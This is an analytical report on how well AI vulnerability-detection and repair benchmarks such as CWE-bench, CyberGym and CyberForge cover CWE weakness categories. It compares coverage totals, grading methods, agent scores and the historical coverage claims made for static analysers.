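AI labellers also seem weak in some of the categories where better labels would most improve a coverage map. In CWE's grouping for authorization errors, the audit tool was wrong and the NVD right in 51.2% of 201 cases, so replacing the NVD's labels with the tool's would have made that part of the map less accurate.

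### How far labels can move a score

Suppose a benchmark copies its labels from the NVD and reports an AI system's success rate in each category. If a share e of the tasks in a category don't belong there, removing them can change the success rate by at most e. It would change by that much only if the system solved all the misplaced tasks and none of the others, or the reverse.

If the benchmark's tasks resembled the records in the audit, contradicted labels could move the score by at most 1.5 percentage points for cross-site scripting, 6.1 for out-of-bounds writes and 11.9 for heap overflows. The real effect would usually be much smaller, since a system is unlikely to succeed on every task with a contradicted label and fail on all the others, or the reverse. Tasks that belong in the category but have another label could move the score further.

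Defensible choices matter more, because relabelling every out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) with the audit's preferred category would move 47.1% of them out of CWE-787 and raise the limit from 6.1 points to 47.1. Many would probably move to closely related memory errors, so a score for memory errors as a whole would change much less than the score for CWE-787.

A wrong label has a larger effect on a category with only one task. If that task is mislabeled, the benchmark doesn't test the category at all, and the system's result, whether 0% or 100%, belongs to a different category.

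## How much of CWE can one broad benchmark cover?

A benchmark's coverage of CWE depends on the total it is measured against, and changing that total can change the figure more than adding tasks does. In November 2026, *CWE-bench* reported the coverage of its 250 tasks against several totals. The tasks cover all ten OWASP categories, 26% of the weaknesses that the paper classes as suitable for this kind of test, and 19% of all weaknesses in CWE.

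### What an agent has to do

Each task starts with a real open-source project in which someone once found a vulnerability. The benchmark's makers inject new vulnerabilities of a single CWE type and give the project to an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. They describe the system and its threat model (broadly, who might attack it and what needs protecting), but don't tell the agent what kind of weakness to look for, where to look or how many places need fixing. The agent has an hour and no internet access.

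The makers give the example of a file server with a path-traversal flaw, which lets outsiders read files beyond the shared directory by sending a crafted file name. An attacker needs only one piece of code that builds file paths unsafely, while a defender has to find and fix every such piece and can't turn off downloads, because the server exists to provide them.

To grade a patch, a program runs exploits (working attacks) against the injected vulnerabilities, then tests the project's normal functions. The attempt scores 1 if the patch blocks all the exploits and the normal functions still work, and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fixes only most of the vulnerabilities scores 0.

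An automatic grader may accept a patch that stops a program from crashing without fixing the underlying bug. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that benchmark scores often fail to distinguish such patches from real fixes. During the development of CWE-bench, panels of AI judges inspected patches and assessed how well they resisted variations on the attack, among other things. People then reviewed the cases where the judges and the grading program disagreed. They sometimes added tests to catch incomplete repairs, and sometimes replaced tests that had rejected a correct repair because it differed from the expected one. The AI judges play no part in the final scores.

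The grading program also has to reject the fix that developers published for the project's original vulnerability, so an agent can't pass by remembering it. Collinear AI (2026), the company that makes the benchmark, describes a task about revoking tokens, which give users or programs access to a service. Three of four leading agents fixed the places that the public record of the flaw mentions but missed one that the company had added, and scored zero.

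### One score for finding and repairing

A pass is good evidence that the agent found the vulnerability, although an agent that tightened every check it found might occasionally pass without recognising the flaw. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have missed the vulnerability, repaired only part of it, broken something else or run out of time. An attempt also counts as a failure if the model's provider declines the request, for example because of a safety filter.

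The pass rate is therefore closer to a lower limit on how often an agent finds the vulnerabilities than to a measure of that rate. Suppose one agent finds all the injected vulnerabilities in 80% of its attempts and repairs them correctly in 84% of those, while another finds them all in 67% of its attempts and repairs them correctly every time. Both would score about 67%, even though the first is better at finding vulnerabilities.

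Other tests suggest that how hard repair is for AI depends on the flaws and the standard. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) scores detecting, exploiting and patching separately, and OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 90% on patching but only 32.5% on exploiting. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports a low success rate for ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex vulnerabilities, even though the models had information about what to fix. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code. The study required a patch to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing the software's behaviour, which is close to CWE-bench's rule. So some of the failures on CWE-bench are probably failures of repair, though its published pass rates don't show how many. The company behind CWE-bench has released the agents'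 patches and the grading logs for the public tasks, which would help answer that question.

The score is also a poor measure of false alarms. An agent can rewrite harmless code without penalty as long as the project still works. Every project it receives also has at least one flaw, which someone reviewing ordinary software can't assume.

### Versions and similar names

Two unrelated benchmarks share the name CVE-Bench. The one in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. The one in *CVE-Bench*, by Wang, Liu and Xiao (2025), tests whether agents can repair vulnerabilities from the CVE list. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compares detection methods using CWE-Bench-Java, a hand-picked collection of real vulnerabilities in Java projects.

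CWE-bench has two versions. Collinear AI launched the first on 2 September 2026 with 100 tasks covering 54 CWE types, and kept all of the tasks private. *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) announced the larger version two months later, with 100 public tasks and 150 held-out ones, kept private so that later models can't train on them. The best single-attempt pass rate was 47% in September and 67.1% in November, but the difference doesn't measure progress because both the tasks and the agents had changed.

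In the September announcement, the company's chief executive, Nazneen Rajani, said that CWE-bench applies "all known vulnerabilities" to known software. Rajani may have meant only that the flaws were of familiar kinds, but a reader could easily think the benchmark covered every known type of weakness. Its 54 types were less than 6% of the weaknesses in CWE at the time.

### Four totals for the same tasks

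The table shows how far the choice of total changes the coverage of the November version.

| Total | Covered | Out of | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 categories | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| CWE entries in those categories | 114 | 248 | 46% |
| Weaknesses in CWE-bench's own ten classes | 183 | 694 | 26% |
| All active weaknesses in CWE 5.0 | 183 | 956 | 19% |

Covering all ten OWASP categories sounds the most impressive but takes the least work. OWASP (2025), the non-profit organisation behind the list, assigns between 5 and 40 CWE entries to each category. A benchmark covers a category if it has a task for any one of its entries, so ten tasks could be enough. CWE-bench covers at least two entries in each category. Its September version already covered all ten categories, so this count stayed the same when the number of CWE types more than tripled.

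A benchmark can cover a category but test only some of its weaknesses, as CWE-bench does with security logging and alerting. It has tasks for forged log entries (CWE-117) and for sensitive information in logs (CWE-532), but none for insufficient logging (CWE-778). An agent could do well on both kinds of task without noticing that a product keeps no record of an attack.

OWASP uses broad categories partly because testers label the same flaw differently. Broad categories make OWASP coverage less sensitive to these disagreements, but they also make full coverage much easier to reach.

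The 46% in the table is the share of OWASP's individual entries that CWE-bench includes, or 114 of 248. OWASP assigns the other 71 of CWE-bench's 185 types (38%) to no category. Most of the benchmark's memory errors are among those 71, including writing outside a buffer, using memory after freeing it, and treating one type of data as another. OWASP's list is about web applications, whose programmers mostly use languages that manage memory automatically. A benchmark could leave out all the memory errors, which matter a great deal in browsers and operating systems, and still cover all ten OWASP categories.

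To calculate the 26%, the benchmark's makers extended their own ten classes to the whole of CWE 5.0. They put each weakness without a task in the same class as the nearest weakness with one in CWE's hierarchy, where that was clear, and placed the rest by hand. This put 694 weaknesses inside the ten classes and left 262 outside. The 694 are a sensible total for judging how far this benchmark could grow, but its makers also decided which weaknesses it could reasonably leave out.

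Dividing by all 956 active weaknesses avoids that problem, and 956 is the only one of the four totals that matches the phrase "all of CWE". The benchmark covers 183 instead of 185 because MITRE withdrew two of the types in version 5.0, CWE-377 (insecure temporary files) and CWE-613 (login sessions that last too long). The benchmark still has tasks for both, and those tasks still contain real flaws.

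Another way to measure coverage is to count only the weaknesses that appear in real vulnerability records. OWASP found 643 different CWE numbers on CVE records, and GCVE lists 765 in its own database. Even if both sets include all 185 of CWE-bench's types, the benchmark would cover 29% of OWASP's total and 24% of GCVE's. These totals leave out weaknesses that nobody has reported in a product, which seems fair for a test of finding vulnerabilities. However, they depend on how people label records, and they can change quickly; OWASP's count was only 241 in 2021.

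### Why access control has the lowest coverage

Coverage also varies a great deal among CWE-bench's own classes.

| Class | Tasks | CWE entries with a task | CWE entries in class | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 27 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Supply chain and data integrity | 18 | 13 | 29 | 45% |
| Cryptography and secrets | 28 | 23 | 56 | 41% |
| Trust boundaries and request handling | 18 | 14 | 43 | 33% |
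| Authentication and sessions | 23 | 17 | 55 | 31% |
| Memory and resource safety | 40 | 33 | 135 | 24% |
| Information exposure and logging | 25 | 14 | 60 | 23% |
| Error handling and logic flaws | 17 | 11 | 54 | 20% |
| Input validation and parsing | 25 | 18 | 98 | 18% |
| Access control | 29 | 20 | 124 | 16% |

Access control has two more tasks than injection, but its coverage is lower, mainly because the class contains three times as many CWE entries.

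Some of those entries are very narrow. The benchmark classifies path traversal (CWE-22) as access control, and CWE has about eighteen more specific entries beneath it, many for particular patterns of dots and slashes in a file name. Under the benchmark's sorting rule, these should also count as access control. Adding a task for each would raise the class's coverage from 16% to about 31% without testing any new kind of permission check.

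Measured coverage can also be too low because each task counts towards only one CWE entry. CWE-bench has a task for writing outside a buffer (CWE-787), but the more specific entries for stack and heap overflows (CWE-121 and CWE-122) count as uncovered. If the injected flaw is a stack overflow, the task tests CWE-121 without counting towards it. In other places, a weakness and a special case of it both count as covered, such as failing to release a resource (CWE-772) and failing to release memory (CWE-401).

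In the ten classes, 511 CWE entries have no task, and the benchmark's makers say all of them would fit the existing format. More than half are in access control, memory safety or input validation. If each task still targeted one entry, covering them would take at least 511 more tasks, about twice as many as the benchmark has now. Most entries would still have only one task.

### Weaknesses that an exploit can't test

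The 262 entries outside the classes fall into six groups.

| Group | Entries | Could a similar benchmark test them? |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality and maintainability | 115 | No, because there is nothing to exploit |
| Hardware design | 102 | Yes, using simulated hardware |
| Too general to classify | 26 | Only through more specific entries |
| User interface and human factors | 9 | Not with an exploit |
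| Intentionally malicious code | 8 | Yes, by asking the agent to find and remove it |
| Behaviour of machine-learning models | 2 | Not with an exploit |

Code-quality entries, such as those for dead code, excessive complexity and missing documentation, make up 12% of CWE. They give an attacker nothing to exploit, so a grading program that relies on exploits cannot tell the original code from the repaired version. People could judge whether an AI system notices overly complex code, but that would test code review more than the ability to find vulnerabilities.

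User-interface weaknesses include missing warnings and homoglyphs, characters that look alike and can make a false web address seem genuine. An automatic exploit can't test whether a repair works, because that depends on what a person notices, but an experiment with users could. The two machine-learning entries concern how a model behaves rather than the code that calls it. The makers say no exploit can confirm a repair for these either, though researchers could presumably measure how often the model goes wrong before and after a change.

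The main obstacle to covering hardware weaknesses is the benchmark's format. CWE-bench proposes giving agents the code that describes a chip's design and running simulations instead of exploits. Removing the 102 hardware entries from the total would raise the benchmark's coverage from 19% to 21%.

A benchmark that relies only on simulation may not cover every CWE entry. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) describes the mismatches in CWE-1461 as problems that "simulation alone may miss", so a benchmark that covers them would also have to check the circuitry.

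Generating good hardware tasks could be difficult too. *CWEEP* (2026) ran an automatic scanner over chip designs that a language model had generated to contain flaws of 13 chosen CWE types. The scanner reported six types, three of which were not among the 13. The researchers didn't check the reports by hand, so some may be false alarms. They also found that many of the flaws reused the same few templates, so a large set of tasks built this way would be less varied than its size suggests.

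Covering malicious code, such as a logic bomb that does damage on a chosen date, would require changing only the request. Agents would have to find and remove code that a programmer had planted on purpose. This might be harder than the present search, since the programmer would have tried to hide the code.

The 26 general entries include eight of CWE's ten pillars. The other two, CWE-693 (failure of a protection mechanism) and CWE-703 (mishandling of unusual conditions), are in the benchmark, but success on one task provides almost no evidence about the rest of a pillar.

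With every gap in its ten classes filled, CWE-bench would cover 73% of CWE. Adding hardware and malicious code would bring it to 84%. The rest consists of the 26 general entries and 126 that no exploit can test, so no benchmark of this kind could cover all of CWE.

### What the agents achieved

The makers tested eleven agents, giving each four attempts at every task. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@4 is the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in four attempts. The table lists the four leading agents, a much cheaper one and the one with the lowest pass@1.

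| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

These scores are high for agents that were not told what to look for. Results were similar on the public and held-out tasks, with pass@1 differing by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

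Agents with similar pass@1 scores differed in consistency. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks on all four attempts, more than any other agent, and another 44 on only some attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 132 on all four and another 66 on only some, so it gained more from retries. Those gains would be harder to get in ordinary use, because the grading program identifies which of the four patches works, while software maintainers have no ready-made exploits for vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

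Combining agents also helped. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks at least once, and adding Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon raised the total to 226. All three agents solved only 159 of these. The makers take this as evidence that the agents have different abilities, which is probably true in part. But the three agents had twelve attempts on each task between them, and a single agent would also have solved more tasks with twelve attempts than with four. The other eight agents added just four tasks to the 226, and no agent solved the remaining 20.

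Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each had the best score in three of the ten classes, Gemini 4 Argon in two and Muse Wonder in one, with a tie in the remaining class. The hardest class was trust boundaries and request handling, which includes mistakes about where a message came from and whether to trust it. The best agents scored 58.3% there, and the average agent 44.7%. Authentication and sessions was the next hardest, with a best score of 59.8%. Supply chain and data integrity was among the easiest, as was cryptography and secrets. GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% and 79.5% on them, respectively.

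Differences this large between hard and easy classes are probably real, but the small leads within a class may not be. The trust-boundary class has only 18 tasks, so each task is worth 5.6 percentage points.

The results also differed by programming language. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score for C and C++, at 75.0%, while no agent did better than 58.6% in Python. The mix of weaknesses differs between languages, so this doesn't show that Python code is harder to secure.

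CWE-bench also fits a statistical model that places agents' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. The model predicts that even the strongest agent would solve 66 of the tasks less than half the time, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78 tasks. A much easier standard is to succeed at least once on a CWE type. Claude Opus 5.5 met it for at least 133 of the 185 types, since each task targets one type and it never solved 52 of the tasks. The eleven agents together met it for at least 165. A map of these results would have few blank cells among the types that CWE-bench tests, but another 773 of CWE's active weaknesses would have no result.

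## Which categories do benchmarks test most, and which do they miss?

Several of the largest benchmarks of AI's ability to find or repair vulnerabilities test almost only memory errors in C and C++. They have many more tasks than CWE-bench for the categories they cover, but they include few of the categories it misses.

### Where benchmarks get their vulnerabilities

Benchmark builders need vulnerabilities that they can reproduce and whose fixes they can check. The sources they take these vulnerabilities from largely determine which categories they test.

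One source of benchmark tasks is OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has run since 2016. It tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs until one causes an error. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has 1,507 tasks built from OSS-Fuzz records. In each task, an AI agent gets a program's code and a short description of a known vulnerability, and has to create an input that triggers it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses the same service for 920 tasks in which the agent has to find a vulnerability, trigger it and repair it.

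Other benchmarks use public reports. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 vulnerabilities from CVE records, and LiveCVEBench draws on CVE records too. BountyBench uses flaws for which companies paid rewards, known as bug bounties. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reports about the Linux kernel and about V8 and SpiderMonkey, which run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox.

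A third method is to inject vulnerabilities. ZeroDayBench and *PatchBench* (2026) put them into real projects. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write whole programs around a chosen CWE type. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used injected vulnerabilities in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems together found 54 of 70 injected vulnerabilities and repaired 43. They also found 18 real ones that the organisers hadn't planted.

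In the table, a dagger marks figures that come from another benchmark's paper, usually *CWE-bench*. A dash means the cited papers give no figure.

| Benchmark | Tasks | CWE types | OWASP categories | Languages | Source of flaws | What the agent is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 88† | – | Mostly C and C++ | OSS-Fuzz | Description of the flaw |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | – | 1† | Mostly C and C++ | OSS-Fuzz | To look for memory errors |
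| SEC-bench Pro | 344 | – | – | C and C++ | Public reports | Type of flaw and where to look |
| PatchBench | 213† | 16† | 1† | C and C++† | Injected | Triggering input and error report |
| PatchEval, all | 1,000 | 65 | – | Go, JavaScript, Python | CVE records | Description of the flaw |
| PatchEval, runnable | 230 | 39 | 7† | Go, JavaScript, Python | CVE records | Description of the flaw |
| LiveCVEBench | 190† | 74† | 9† | 14† | CVE records | Bug report |
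| ZeroDayBench | 22† | 15† | 4† | 6† | Injected | Varies over five levels |
| SecProbe | 353 | 151 | At least 5† | 6 | Injected into AI-written programs | What the software should do |
| BountyBench | 40 | – | 9 | – | Bug bounties | Varies |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | 70 | – | – | C and Java | Injected | Nothing, or a recent code change |

The CWE counts are the least dependable figures here, because researchers can report very different counts for the same benchmark. For SEC-bench, the predecessor of SEC-bench Pro, Wei and colleagues list 17 CWE types and Luo and colleagues list 25. For the CVE-Bench that tests repair, they list 103 and 16, respectively. The two teams may have used different labels or different levels of the CWE hierarchy. CyberGym's 88 types are also hard to interpret, since the CyberGym paper sorts the tasks into 28 kinds of crash, most of them memory errors.

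Many of these benchmarks don't test whether an agent can find a flaw. LiveCVEBench covers nine OWASP categories, but its agents start from a bug report, so success shows they can repair flaws in those categories. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 repaired 87.1% of vulnerabilities when it had a crash report and an input that triggered each one, but succeeded in 65.9% of tasks when it had to find the vulnerability itself.

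Even those successes are hard to assign to categories. Only 22.2% of GPT-5.4's attempts also fixed the vulnerability on record, so in about two-thirds of its successes it had repaired something else. Crediting each success to the recorded vulnerability's category would often credit the wrong one. The instructions also tell agents to look for memory errors and name several kinds, whereas an agent reviewing ordinary software would have to decide for itself what to look for.

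### Why memory errors dominate

Three kinds of crash account for 60% of CyberGym's tasks: reading past the end of a heap buffer (458 tasks), using memory before the program has written to it (287) and reading from an invalid address (163).

The main reason is that software can confirm these errors without human judgment. A sanitizer adds checks to a program, especially on its use of memory, and stops the program with a report when a check fails. Wang and colleagues run an agent's input on the program before and after the developers' repair, and count it as a success if only the unrepaired version crashes.

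A missing permission check doesn't trigger a sanitizer crash. The program shows one customer another customer's invoice and keeps running normally. A grading program can detect the flaw only if somebody has written rules for who may see which invoice, and each application needs its own rules. Shi and colleagues list logic flaws, injection, concurrency errors and web security problems as types that don't trigger sanitizer crashes.

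The other reason is that OSS-Fuzz provides a large supply of vulnerabilities. By May 2025, it had found more than 13,000 in about 1,000 projects, and it keeps an input that triggers each one. An archive called ARVO had already packaged many of them so researchers could run them, and it supplied 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks.

Working from CVE records takes much more labour. Wei and colleagues found a public triggering input or test for 442 of their 1,000 vulnerabilities, and got 192 of these to work, allowing two hours for each. They then spent up to two hours on each of the 558 without one and succeeded with 38. Requiring a working test left 230 tasks and cut the number of CWE types covered by two-fifths, from 65 to 39.

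*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of injecting vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects to make training material for AI agents. One method chose places that existing fuzzing tools could reach, and produced 643 vulnerabilities of 15 CWE types. The other let AI agents choose places more freely, and produced 391 vulnerabilities of 62 types. Relying on fuzzing tools therefore seems to narrow the range of flaws, even when the programming languages stay the same.

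Automatic checks can also find flaws other than memory errors. Java manages memory automatically, so the AI Cyber Challenge used Jazzer, a Java fuzzing tool that can also report when outside input reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. This works well for injection flaws because the dangerous operations are similar in many programs, while permission rules differ much more between applications.

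### The long tail in CyberForge

CyberForge reports the number of vulnerabilities in each of its 63 categories. This breakdown shows that the number of categories in a benchmark reveals little about how its vulnerabilities are distributed among them.

| Vulnerabilities in the category | Categories | Vulnerabilities in total | Share of all 1,034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 4 | 586 | 57% |
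| 10 to 60 | 13 | 354 | 34% |
| 3 to 5 | 12 | 44 | 4% |
| 1 or 2 | 34 | 50 | 5% |

The four largest categories in CyberForge are out-of-bounds reads (194 vulnerabilities), off-by-one errors (147), null pointer errors (134) and copying data without checking its size (111). More than half of the 63 categories have only one or two vulnerabilities each. Removing these 50 vulnerabilities would barely change an agent's overall score, but it would reduce the number of categories to 29.

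The 63 CWE entries also overlap. Stack overflows, heap overflows and out-of-bounds writes have separate entries, and so does the broader class that contains all three. Three other entries, CWE-189, CWE-264 and CWE-399, are groups of weaknesses rather than individual weaknesses.

An uneven mix of categories matters less in training data than in a test, and Lbath and colleagues don't present the corpus as a measure of complete ability. But a benchmark with the same mix could accurately be described as covering 63 categories while providing almost no evidence about most of them.

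### How the mix compares with real vulnerabilities

One standard for judging the mix of categories in benchmarks is MITRE's Top 25 for 2025, which combines frequency with severity. A 2023 MITRE list uses a catalogue kept by CISA to rank the ten weaknesses most associated with vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. The table covers the first ten entries of the Top 25 and the remaining entries from the 2023 list, with CyberForge's counts for comparison.

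| Weakness | Top 25 rank | Exploited rank | In CyberForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting: running an attacker's code in a web page (CWE-79) | 1 | – | 0 |
| SQL injection: changing a database query (CWE-89) | 2 | – | 0 |
| Cross-site request forgery: making a user's browser send an unwanted request (CWE-352) | 3 | – | 0 |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 4 | – | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 5 | 3 | 21 |
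| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Using memory after freeing it (CWE-416) | 7 | 1 | 25 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 8 | – | 194 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 10 | – | 0 |
| Unsafe rebuilding of objects from outside data (CWE-502) | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Heap overflow (CWE-122) | 16 | 2 | 39 |
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 18 | 4 | 52 |
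| Missing authentication for a critical function (CWE-306) | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| Making a server send requests for an attacker (CWE-918) | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Treating one type of data as another (CWE-843) | – | 8 | 0 |

Memory errors make up seven of the Top 25 and four of the ten exploited weaknesses, so either list justifies giving them a large share of a benchmark. But a benchmark that tested only memory errors would miss most of both lists, including the four highest-ranked weaknesses in the Top 25.

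CyberGym also has far more invalid reads than invalid writes, with 882 tasks involving a read and 218 a write. But MITRE ranks out-of-bounds writes above out-of-bounds reads, and of the two, only writes appear in the exploited list. Writes are often more useful to attackers because they can change what a program does, though Heartbleed showed how much harm a read can cause. Some of the recorded reads may stem from other mistakes, since a sanitizer reports the error it detects, which may not be the root cause.

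A benchmark can cover many CWE types and still miss some of the most common weaknesses. CWE-bench has tasks for 185 types but only 18 of MITRE's Top 25. Some of the seven omissions matter little, because its tasks for out-of-bounds writes may include stack or heap overflows. But it has no task labelled as operating-system command injection, which is high on both of MITRE's lists.

### The categories that benchmarks neglect

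Access-control weaknesses are the most clearly under-represented. Missing authorization ranks fourth in the Top 25, three other access-control entries rank lower, and OWASP puts broken access control first among its ten risks. CyberForge has no vulnerabilities labelled as missing authorization and two labelled as incorrect authorization. Benchmarks that rely on sanitizers can hardly test either. Missing authentication, where a product doesn't check who a user is before allowing an important action, has the same problem and appears on both MITRE lists.

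Business logic is harder to assess because CWE has no weaknesses specific to it for either list to rank. A benchmark could match the frequency of every CWE label and still contain very few business logic flaws. *Discovery or Memorization?* is a rare attempt to test for them directly, with 132 tasks.

Concurrency errors occur when the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. CyberForge has three under the main entry, CWE-362. SEC-bench Pro includes some in browsers and the Linux kernel, but its Linux tasks detect them through the memory errors they cause. A timing error that causes no memory error, such as one that lets a customer spend the same balance twice, would need a different test. CWE-362 is on neither MITRE list, so the reason to test it more is the harm such errors can do rather than how often they appear.

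CyberGym's ten tasks from wolfSSL, an encryption library, test whether the library handles memory safely, not whether its cryptography is sound. A sanitizer wouldn't detect the library accepting a forged certificate. Cryptographic weaknesses appear on neither list, yet a mistake in a widely used library can affect a very large number of products.

None of the benchmarks compared here test for hardware weaknesses, although these make up about a tenth of CWE. A benchmark built to match the full catalogue would have a similar share of its tasks on hardware, while one built to match either MITRE list would have none.

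### Which standard should a benchmark match?

Matching the catalogue is the only approach that makes benchmark builders look at weaknesses that rarely appear in vulnerability records. SecProbe can produce a task for a weakness that has no suitable public example. One AI agent researches the weakness, others design and build a program that contains it, and automatic checks confirm that the program works and that the exploit succeeds. The best agent tested solved only 28.33% of the tasks. However, AI writes the vulnerable programs, and *CWE-bench* argues that such code differs from real software.

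A benchmark that matches how often each category is reported gives more weight to the most reported ones. Wei and colleagues used frequency as a filter, keeping only the 110 of 943 CWE entries that had more than 100 CVE records. They then removed entries that didn't suit their three programming languages or had too few public repairs. But matching frequency can leave less common categories with few tasks. Cross-site scripting accounted for 16% of the open-source vulnerabilities that Nong and colleagues audited, and missing authorization for 1.5%. A 250-task benchmark with that mix would have about 40 tasks for the first and four for the second.

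How often a weakness is reported also depends on what people look for. Fuzzing tools find many memory errors, which makes these errors look more common in the records relative to flaws that nobody searches for automatically. A benchmark with the same proportions would be a poor test of whether AI can find what existing methods miss.

Harm is closer to what most users care about, but it's hard to measure. Lists of exploited vulnerabilities leave out undetected attacks and reflect which products attackers chose. Bug bounties offer another measure of harm. The 86 V8 reports in SEC-bench Pro that qualified for rewards earned $1,540,750, or about $17,900 each, so by this measure a benchmark about a single browser component can matter a great deal. But rewards depend on a company's budget and on how much it fears a particular attack, and many organisations pay nothing.

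The most natural standard for comparing AI with experts would be the flaws that specialists find when they review software. Much of that work is confidential, so public CVE records and bounties show only part of it.

The recall claim has to hold in each category separately, so the overall mix of tasks matters less than whether each category has enough of them. A benchmark that matched how often each category occurs in real software would have the fewest tasks in rare categories, where there is already the least evidence. Roughly equal numbers of varied tasks in each category would test the claim better, even though no real product has such a mix.

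### The case for narrow benchmarks

A benchmark of memory errors can still be more informative than a broad one with unreliable grading. CyberGym averages 54 tasks per crash type, while SecProbe averages just over two per CWE type. With more tasks per type, researchers can compare agents more precisely and see which variations of a flaw the agents fail on.

Sanitizers can also confirm flaws that aren't on a benchmark's list of known flaws. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 projects without describing any vulnerability to them. The models caused 72 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 25 different vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. A benchmark that checks only for known flaws would not have counted these.

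However, the grading can be wrong. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of grading the same attempts on SEC-bench Pro. Counting every crash gave agents credit for triggering unrelated bugs. Requiring the repaired version to run cleanly, much as CyberGym does, rejected 204 of 464 valid successes, sometimes because the input also triggered a related bug that the repair hadn't fixed. An AI judge that compared evidence from three versions of the program did much better. Of the successes it accepted, 99.1% were valid, and it accepted 97.2% of all valid successes.

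Automatic checks can also overstate how well AI repairs vulnerabilities. *PatchBench* reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's 300 repair tasks. AI may have nearly mastered this kind of repair, but agents may also have remembered published fixes or prevented only the one crash that the test checks for.

Supporters of narrow benchmarks could also argue that skill with memory errors carries over to other categories. Lbath and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained models on successful repairs of CyberForge's C and C++ vulnerabilities. A 12-billion-parameter model improved from 3.9% to 12.8% on PatchEval, whose tasks are in Go, JavaScript and Python. The researchers conclude that it learned general concepts.

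Their analysis of the same model's work on SEC-bench suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned to test its repairs more often. Before training, the model tested its repair after editing the code in 20.7% of tasks. After training, it did so in 82.7%, but its success rate on the tasks where it tested its repair hardly changed. A habit of testing repairs would help in any category, but it wouldn't teach a model to notice a missing permission check.

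## Does success on a few tasks show ability across a category?

Buyers of security software faced this question long before language models could read code. Static analysers inspect code without running it, usually by looking for patterns their makers have written as rules. Vendors published lists of the CWE entries their analysers could detect, and researchers then measured how many flaws of those types the tools found.

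### Claims without a success rate

The questionnaire for MITRE's CWE Compatibility Program asked vendors how customers could get a list of the CWE entries that the vendor claimed each tool was "effective at locating in software". The reply for Coverity Security Advisor, posted on MITRE's site, directed customers to a list on the vendor's own website. *CWE Coverage Claims Representation (CCR)* (2011), a set of slides from the IT Security Automation Conference, reports that 29 companies had declared 49 products and services compatible by October 2011. The slides combined the vendors' claims into a map of CWE, on which the areas that no tool was claimed to cover would suggest where toolmakers should do more research.

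The Coverage Claims Representation gave these lists a common format. Each claim names a CWE entry, the tool's rules for it, and how closely the two match. For example, MITRE's sample file links cross-site scripting (CWE-79) to one vendor's rule and marks the match as "Exact", meaning the rule and the entry describe the same weakness. The format has no field for how many cross-site scripting flaws the rule finds.

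MITRE acknowledged this limit. Its *Coverage Claims Representation (CCR)* (2011) emphasises the word "claim" because neither the format nor the programme checked what vendors said. Customers could use the claims to make sure their tools were "at least trying to find" the weaknesses that worried them. The format was also meant to help specialised tools, which analysed a few weaknesses deeply but looked inadequate against all of CWE. A precise claim would let buyers judge such a tool on the weaknesses it was designed for. MITRE ended the programme in April 2024.

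### What happened when NIST tested the tools

NIST has held Static Analysis Tool Expositions since 2008. It prepares flawed programs, toolmakers run their products on them, and NIST researchers analyse the reports. Three of the expositions used Juliet, a collection of small test programs from the US National Security Agency. Its first version had about 60,000 programs covering 177 CWE entries, and each flawed piece of code came with a corrected version.

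*Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, an article by the NIST team, gives results for eight anonymous tools on Juliet. Coverage is the share of Juliet's weakness types that a tool reported at all. Applicable recall is the share of flaws in those types that the tool found. Discrimination measures how well a tool told flawed code from the corrected version. The table shows four of the tools.

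| Tool | Coverage | Applicable recall | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 42% | 25% | 86% |
| G | 35% | 2% | 45% |
| H | 31% | 25% | 64% |
| F | 9% | 56% | 93% |

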